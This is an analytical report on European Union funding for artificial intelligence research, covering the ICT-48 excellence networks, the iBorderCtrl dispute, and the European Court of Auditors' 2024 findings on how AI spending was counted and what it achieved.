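Researchers had begun to organise before the call. CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, started in June 2018 and covers all branches of AI. By March 2020 it had more than 350 member groups and institutions in 34 countries. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, was also founded in 2018. It concentrates on machine learning and aims to build a network of top researchers who can compete with the leading centres in the United States and China.

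Members of CLAIRE coordinated four of the five winning projects, and ELLIS had initiated the fifth, ELISE. The two associations overlapped, though. HumanE-AI-Net included members of ELLIS, and ELISE included members of CLAIRE, as CLAIRE noted in its second-anniversary update. CLAIRE's supporters had also been deeply involved in at least six of the 14 network proposals. Since CLAIRE claimed the support of most of Europe's AI community, its members could be expected to lead several winners. The €50 million went to consortia of universities, institutes and companies, not to either association to distribute.

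CLAIRE welcomed the result but called the money "seed funding". *CLAIRE receives broad mandate and funding for shaping "AI made in Europe"* (Karger, 2020) explained that the €50 million should prepare for much larger investments in the near future, because the United States, China and Canada were spending substantially more. Ana Paiva, who was in the leadership of both CLAIRE and TAILOR, pointed out that the limited funding would reach only part of Europe's research community. Although CLAIRE had an interest in arguing for more money, the sums per partner support its view that ICT-48 could connect existing groups but do little to enlarge them.

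New networks of excellence could build on the results of ICT-48, whose grants have ended. Ideal-ist lists a 2026 Horizon Europe topic for these networks, part of a pilot called RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe).

The networks produced research, training links and shared reference material more than finished products. TAILOR used four instruments: a strategic roadmap, a basic research programme, a fund to bring in people from outside the network, and collaboration among its members. According to CLAIRE's *Projects & Collaborations*, VISION and CLAIRE also planned a series of workshops with HumanE-AI-Net and TAILOR, where companies from one industry would meet AI researchers and agree on common research problems. The European Court of Auditors later criticised the networks for lacking private funding and duplicating taxonomies of AI research.

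### How far the topics paid for trustworthy AI

In its April 2018 communication, the Commission attached a principle of "responsible AI" to its research plans. ICT-26 had already closed by then, and its only explicit requirement on the subject was that the new research agenda cover ethical, legal and socio-economic aspects. AI4EU did more, with its ethics observatory and a method for designing AI systems around chosen values.

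The Commission gave the subject much more weight in ICT-48. It described "ethical and trustworthy" AI as the trademark of AI made in Europe and listed explainability, freedom from bias, safety, reliability and verifiability (whether people can check that a system behaves as intended) among the research subjects. But these subjects were only part of one of four technology areas. The others were intelligent robots, interaction with people and surroundings, and AI hardware, including AI that runs on local devices. A network could choose any one of the four, so a bid with little safety research was still eligible.

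The 2020 work programme also required EU-funded projects in AI and robotics to "ensure the development of trustworthy AI products and services" and comply with ethical principles. Applicants to ICT-38 had to follow the guidelines of the EU's high-level expert group on AI. Such requirements can affect how every project works, but they do not fund research into making AI safer.

TAILOR is the clearest example of a grant for that purpose. DFKI's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI* describes its researchers' work on explainability, safety, fairness, accountability, reproducibility, privacy and sustainability. They combined machine learning with optimisation and automated reasoning. A system that learns from data may perform well without anyone knowing why. Combining it with a reasoning system, which applies explicit rules that people can inspect, might give some of the advantages of both.

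One concrete result is TAILOR's *Handbook on Trustworthy AI*, an online reference work planned in two versions, for months 22 and 46 of the project. A handbook can give researchers from different branches of AI a common vocabulary, which is useful in a network of 55 partners. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems became safer, but it would be unfair to expect that from one grant of this size.

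The work programme has no separate budget line for trustworthy AI. TAILOR and the ethics topic SU-AI03 together had about €13.5 million, or 5% of the €274 million in the table. This is a minimum, because HumanE-AI-Net, AI4Media and ELISE also had trustworthy AI among their aims, and robotics projects worked on physical safety. As with AI spending as a whole, calculating a proper total would require checking each grant.

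"Safety" in these topics mostly meant reliable software, robots that do not injure people, and protection from attack. None of the topic texts mentions the risk that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves.

### AI for law enforcement and the iBorderCtrl dispute

The three security topics came from a different part of Horizon 2020. The European Commission hoped they would lead to a European AI hub for law enforcement, connected where appropriate to the AI-on-demand platform. It wanted a hub partly because AI requires large investments and it thought smaller countries might fall behind. The police also needed large sets of training data from several countries, which were difficult to share because national and international legislation was lacking.

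SU-AI02 received €17 million of the €20 million. The Commission wanted nearly operational tools for preventing, detecting and investigating crime and for monitoring borders. At least five law-enforcement agencies from five countries had to take part. The tools had to be unbiased and explainable, partly so that courts could accept the resulting evidence. Applicants also had to analyse the effects of AI on democracy.

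SU-AI03 had €1.5 million to study such concerns more closely. It drew 13 proposals, against five for each of the other two topics, according to Ideal-ist. Researchers had to examine the worries of citizens and police officers, but also suggest ways to "stimulate the acceptance" of AI tools. These aims were somewhat at odds, because an independent assessment would have to allow that people might be right to reject some of the tools.

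The Horizon 2020 project iBorderCtrl, which ran from 2016 to 2019 with about €4.5 million from the EU, developed a virtual border guard that questioned travellers through a webcam. Software analysed their facial movements for signs of deception. Critics doubted that anyone can detect lies reliably in this way and warned of discrimination.

Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, requested documents on the project, including its ethical and legal assessments. The EU's Research Executive Agency, which managed the grant, refused access to most of the material, saying that disclosure would harm the consortium's commercial interests. In *Breyer v Research Executive Agency* (2021), the EU's General Court ruled partly in Breyer's favour, finding that the agency should have released the parts that were not commercially sensitive but could withhold the rest. Breyer appealed for wider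 access, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023.

The Commission replied to critics that iBorderCtrl was a research project and that it had not planned to deploy a working system. This reply addressed the fear that border guards were about to use the software on every traveller, but not the objection that the EU had paid to develop a lie detector with a doubtful scientific basis. The court's decision left the public with only part of the evidence needed to judge how the project's own reviewers had dealt with that problem.

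## What was spent, and what the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors checks how the EU's institutions spend public money. In May 2024 it published *EU Artificial Intelligence ambition*, the first audit of how effectively the Commission had helped to develop AI in Europe. The auditors found that the Commission had granted €1.4 billion for AI in 2018–2020, just short of its €1.5 billion target. They found much less evidence of what the money had achieved, partly because the Commission had set no goals specific to AI and did not follow projects after they ended.

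### Counting grants by their titles

The Commission did not systematically record which of its 2014–2020 grants were for AI, so the auditors took the grant data from its management systems and searched the project titles for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "deep learning". They then added up the EU's contribution to the signed grants that matched. Of the €1.4 billion, €0.2 billion went to countries outside the EU.

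The auditors' chart shows €0.4 billion for 2014–2017, while the Commission had put the same four years at €1.1 billion. The auditors also found that companies received €0.8 billion, or 43.9% of the AI grants, which implies a total of about €1.8 billion for all seven years. This supports the lower figure, because adding €0.4 billion to the €1.4 billion for 2018–2020 gives the same total. The check is rough, because the percentage covers only two of the programme's three pillars.

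The two counts lead to very different growth rates:

| Count | 2014–2017 | 2018–2020 | Average per year | Growth in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | €1.1 billion | €1.5 billion (promised) | €275 million, then €500 million | 82% (officially "around 70%") |
| Auditors | €0.4 billion | €1.4 billion | €100 million, then €467 million | 367% |

By the auditors' count, annual funding was 4.7 times as high in the second period, although the figures are rounded and the true multiple could be anywhere from 4 to 5.5. The Commission's €1.1 billion and the auditors' €1.4 billion come from different methods, so it is a coincidence that comparing them gives a 70% rise in annual funding, exactly as promised.

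### Growth or relabelling

A title search counts the projects labelled as AI. It would have missed SWEEPER, a pepper-picking robot that used deep learning, unless the auditors also searched for words such as "robot". Consortia had little reason to put "AI" in their titles when the calls were for robotics, but by 2020 AI was at the head of the main ICT call, which gave them a good reason to use the term for the same kind of work.

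If the Commission's two totals were right, the auditors' method identified 36% of the AI funding in the first period and 93% in the second. This could have happened without researchers changing what they worked on. Some of the growth was certainly real, since the topics for the platform and the excellence centres were new. But an almost fivefold increase is implausible, because robotics and big data were already receiving large sums in 2014.

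The partnerships' funding shows how much the AI total depends on the counting method. The robotics and big data partnerships received about €1.1 billion from Horizon 2020, but grants planned with partnerships made up only 14% of the auditors' AI total, or around €250 million. The remaining €850 million or so went to projects that the auditors did not count as AI, although the Commission included robotics and big data in its own figure.

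Adding that €850 million to the auditors' €1.8 billion gives €2.65 billion, close to the €2.6 billion that the Commission spent or promised over the seven years. The match is partly a coincidence, because the Commission also counted work in areas such as health and transport. Still, most of the disagreement disappears once robotics and big data are counted the same way in both totals, and the Commission probably kept its promise under its own broader definition.

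The auditors and the European Commission had the same dispute about 2021–2022. The auditors found €1.4 billion in AI grants, €0.6 billion below the target, and blamed the shortfall on the late start of Horizon Europe. The Commission replied that it had mobilised more than €3 billion for the same period. It relied on a tagging system, introduced in 2023, that records the use of AI in every part of Horizon Europe. Timing may explain some of the gap, since the auditors counted signed grants and the Commission referred to money in calls for proposals.

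A third estimate, higher still, comes from a study by the organisation Eticas, which put EU funding for AI projects at €10 billion in 2014–2020 (cited in Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, a paper for the OECD). Eticas included several EU funding sources, so its total is not directly comparable with figures for Horizon 2020 alone.

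The auditors could have searched more widely, because CORDIS also holds a long description of each project's objectives and a set of subject codes. *Mapping leadership and communities in EU-funded research through network analysis* (Morea, Soraci and De Stefano, 2024) used both to study hydrogen research. It selected projects by subject code, then used a language model to determine from the descriptions whether hydrogen was the main focus or one of several applications. The same distinction for AI would separate a machine-learning project from a robotics project that uses some machine learning.

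Money labelled as AI funding can also go to companies that may not work on AI. Horizon 2020 backed a pilot scheme, run by the European Investment Fund, that provided venture capital for AI and blockchain companies. The auditors looked up 20 of its 155 recipients online and found substantial evidence of either technology at only six. The evidence for another 12 was thin or unsupported, and two had been dissolved. The private fund managers who chose the companies did not have to show any expertise in assessing AI.

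### How AI grants compared with other grants

The auditors compared their AI grants with Horizon 2020 as a whole:

| Measure | AI grants | Horizon 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Patent applications per €10 million | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| EU co-financing rate | 74% | 78% |
| Share of funding to companies | 43.9% | 43% |
| Share to small and medium-sized companies | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Grants with recipients in three or more member states | 42% | 28% |

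AI grants did best on cooperation between countries. Organisations from all member states took part, although those in richer countries worked together more often. The comparison probably makes AI look slightly better than it was, because Horizon 2020 also gave many fellowships and European Research Council grants to single institutions. If AI had fewer of these, its share of international projects would be higher for that reason alone.

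The EU paid 74% of the total cost of AI projects, a share known as the co-financing rate. Other funders therefore added about 35 cents for every euro from the EU, compared with 28 cents across Horizon 2020 as a whole. The Commission had wanted its AI plans to attract more national and private money, but the auditors did not consider this difference a significant improvement.

The Commission answered that most AI technologies were still at an early stage, so it mainly used research grants that cover 100% of costs. This is a fair explanation, but it means the Commission largely set the rate itself by choosing the type of grant. The Commission also pointed to Digital Europe, where private partners usually pay at least half, and to a Horizon Europe pilot that lowers the EU's share to 60% for some projects close to the market.

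### Whether patents are a fair test

AI projects that had ended produced 25% fewer patent applications per euro than the programme average. They also missed the original targets, the most ambitious of which was three applications per €10 million in the Industrial Leadership pillar. The auditors concluded that the EU needed more applied AI research with results that companies could sell.

Inventors can patent an algorithm if it solves a technical problem and has a possible industrial use, and many do. Applicants worldwide filed more than 30 times as many AI patents in 2021 as in 2015. Europe and Central Asia accounted for only 4% of them, against 62% for East Asia and the Pacific. The Commission wanted to turn European research into products, so low patent numbers should have worried it.

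Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022) noted in *AI Watch*, a study by Commission staff, that many AI technologies are not patentable and that publications are a better indicator of research activity than patents. They averaged the two indicators to estimate research spending. According to OECD data in the audit, the EU had more peer-reviewed AI publications in 2022 than any other part of the world, although this count covers all European research, not just Horizon 2020.

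Some of the largest AI grants were also unlikely to lead to patents. Under the Industrial Leadership target, the €20 million for AI4EU should have produced six patent applications, but building a shared platform or a research network creates few patentable inventions. The title search may also have lowered the rate by favouring projects on algorithms over robotics projects, whose grippers, sensors and tools are easier to patent.

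AI projects were also newer. About 78% of the AI funding the auditors counted came in 2018–2020, while the programme as a whole had planned only about half of its budget for those years. Comparing only finished projects removes some of this bias, but a project that ended in 2022 had less time to apply for a patent than one that ended in 2018. The Commission did not collect patent data after Horizon 2020 projects closed, so later patents are missing.

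The patent rate is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the research. It is better evidence about commercial use, but a difference of 0.22 applications per €10 million is still too small to show that the Commission chose the wrong kind of project. The Commission did not dispute the figures and replied that under Horizon Europe it would collect results after projects end.

### The partnerships' private investment

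The two partnerships reported that industry had invested more than it promised:

| Partnership | EU funding: target and result | Private investment: target and reported result | EU share of project costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics, 2014–2020 | €0.7 billion; €0.7 billion | €2.1 billion; €2.5 billion | 91% |
| Big data, 2015–2020 | €0.5 billion; €0.4 billion | €2 billion; €2.3 billion | 85% |
| AI, data and robotics, 2021–2027 | €1.3 billion; no result yet | €1.3 billion; no result yet | No result yet |

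The auditors could not establish whether the private investment figures were reliable. The industry associations had based them on an anonymised survey, so nobody could compare the companies' answers with their accounts. The Commission had not evaluated either partnership after it ended. It was also impossible to tell how much a company would have invested without the partnership, which matters most if the aim was to attract new money.

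Nearly all of the reported €4.8 billion was indirect spending by companies on their own projects, not on EU-funded ones. Within EU-funded projects, the partnerships attracted less outside money than the rest of Horizon 2020. The EU paid 91% of the costs in robotics and 85% in big data, compared with 78% across the programme. Industry paid relatively little towards these projects, although it had influenced their topics.

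The Commission set a private investment target of €1 for every euro of EU funding for the partnership that replaced the robotics and big data partnerships, down from €3 for robotics and €4 for big data. The auditors thought the lower target contradicted the aim of raising private investment. The Commission expects the new partnership to attract private money at a similar rate to its predecessors and plans to track this through the reports of the industry association ADRA.

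The auditors also criticised the excellence-centre networks because companies neither helped plan nor co-financed them. The auditors preferred the American AI research institutes set up since 2020, which have private funding and usually concentrate on one sector. This criticism seems a little harsh, because the networks were meant to connect researchers, and one of them, AI4Media, did specialise in a single sector.

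### Three taxonomies and ten projects

Several Commission departments, executive agencies and joint undertakings managed AI funding, as did the European Institute of Innovation and Technology (EIT), but no EU body coordinated their projects. For example, the auditors found that the EU had paid for three separate taxonomies, or classifications of types of AI, with no coordination between them: one from VISION, one from the EIT and one from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own research service. Meanwhile, the Commission had no working classification for its own grants.

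The Commission replied that it coordinated Horizon Europe internally and that ADRA monitored the projects funded through its partnership. But the auditors found that grants planned with the partnerships made up only 15% of Horizon Europe's AI funding by the end of 2022, so this monitoring left out most of the projects.

To see what became of the research, the auditors chose ten finished projects in the environment, smart mobility and industrial robotics. Every Horizon 2020 project needed a plan for using and sharing its results. The Commission monitored these plans while the projects were running, but it did not check afterwards whether anyone had carried them out, and the grant agreements did not require it to.

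One project, which ran from 2019 to 2022, developed cybersecurity for self-driving cars. Its plan for using the results grew from about eight pages in the proposal to 47 halfway through the project and 117 at the end. Nothing reached the market, and the Commission had no evidence that the work had continued.

Only five of the ten grant agreements let the EU object to the owner transferring the results to a country outside the Horizon programmes. In 2021, an American company bought a German company whose software helps AI applications run on complex hardware, and the German company announced that it would transfer its intellectual property to its new parent. The EU agency responsible did not object, but the auditors found its assessment incomplete. At the time, the Commission had no specific guidance on how to make such assessments.

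The Commission would not have known how often EU-funded AI research goes unused, because the rules that applied to all ten projects had the same gap. Ten projects from three fields are too few to show how often this happens. The Commission accepted the recommendation on this point and promised to send grant holders a questionnaire one to four years after their projects end. It has since made the right to object a general rule in the main Horizon Europe programme.

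### Whether the EU reached €20 billion

The Commission's wider target was €20 billion of public and private investment in 2018–2020. Evas and colleagues estimated the actual total from national statistics. They multiplied each country's spending on items such as software, research and the pay of computing specialists by the share of each item they attributed to AI. For computer equipment, they used AI's share of all ICT patents worldwide, which was 1.31% in their higher scenario. In that scenario, a company that bought €100 million of computers for its payroll department would add €1.31 million to the estimate.

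This gave €12.7–16 billion for 2020. Over the three years, the estimates add up to about €31 billion in the lower scenario and €37 billion in the higher one, well above the target. The auditors accepted that the EU had exceeded the target, but added that the gap with the United States had more than doubled, from €4.3 billion in 2018 to €10.5 billion in 2020, counting only the categories for which both had data.

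However, the Commission had derived the €20 billion from an estimate of research and development spending, and such spending made up only 30% of the total in 2020. In the higher scenario, it rose by almost €0.9 billion that year, to about €4.8 billion. Even if it had been as high in 2018 as in 2019, the three-year sum would be less than €13 billion. The EU therefore passed the target easily if training, equipment and software count, but fell far short on research and development alone.

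The estimates also changed a lot between editions. The Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch* report on 2019 put that year's investment at €7.9–9 billion, which Evas and colleagues later raised to roughly €10.6–12.5 billion. They also calculated that in 2020 the EU had reached 64–80% of the later goal of €20 billion a year.

Fonteneau and colleagues, working with Commission officials, then put the 2023 figure at €257 billion, with a range of €220–294 billion. This is 16 times the highest estimate for 2020, and most of the increase must come from the change in method. Skills made up 41% of the new total, and data and equipment made up 37%. An OECD article on the paper, *What gets measured gets managed*, concluded that the EU had "largely met" its annual target. By this measure, the total was more than twelve times the €20 billion target, which suggests that the target is no longer a useful test.

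### Tagging and targets since the audit

The auditors recommended that by the end of 2025 the Commission tag AI spending consistently across the whole EU budget and set measurable performance targets for it. The Commission rejected both recommendations.

On tagging AI spending, the Commission argued that the EU institutions had agreed to track spending on climate, biodiversity and gender equality, and that the laws behind the other programmes did not guarantee the data needed to add AI. It said tagging would also mean more paperwork for grant holders and national authorities. The objection is reasonable for funds that member states manage, but weaker for programmes that the Commission runs itself, since it had already tagged Horizon Europe.

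On targets, the Commission said existing indicators were enough and AI was changing too fast for specific ones. Horizon Europe already collects data on publications and patents, and three of Digital Europe's 14 main indicators concern AI. But those three cover AI test facilities and their outcomes, and don't measure the results of research grants.

EU finance ministers approved the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* on 5 November 2024. According to a summary on the website of EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, the ministers agreed that measurable targets and indicators were needed but should not create extra work for grant holders or member states.

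The Commission agreed to reassess the overall investment target by mid-2025 and to monitor progress regularly. Its main source of figures, AI Watch, ended in 2022, and its work with the OECD is meant to replace it. The new estimates will go to a European AI Observatory, part of the Apply AI Strategy that the Commission launched in 2025. They cover investment across the whole economy, so they cannot be used to identify which EU grants paid for AI or what those grants produced.

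In February 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a much larger goal of €200 billion for AI investment across the EU. By the OECD's broad measure, the EU had already invested more than that in 2023 alone. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) tried to trace the EU's AI money through its current programmes. In EDRi's *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* (2026), Open Future described a "significant transparency gap" between what politicians announce and where the money goes.
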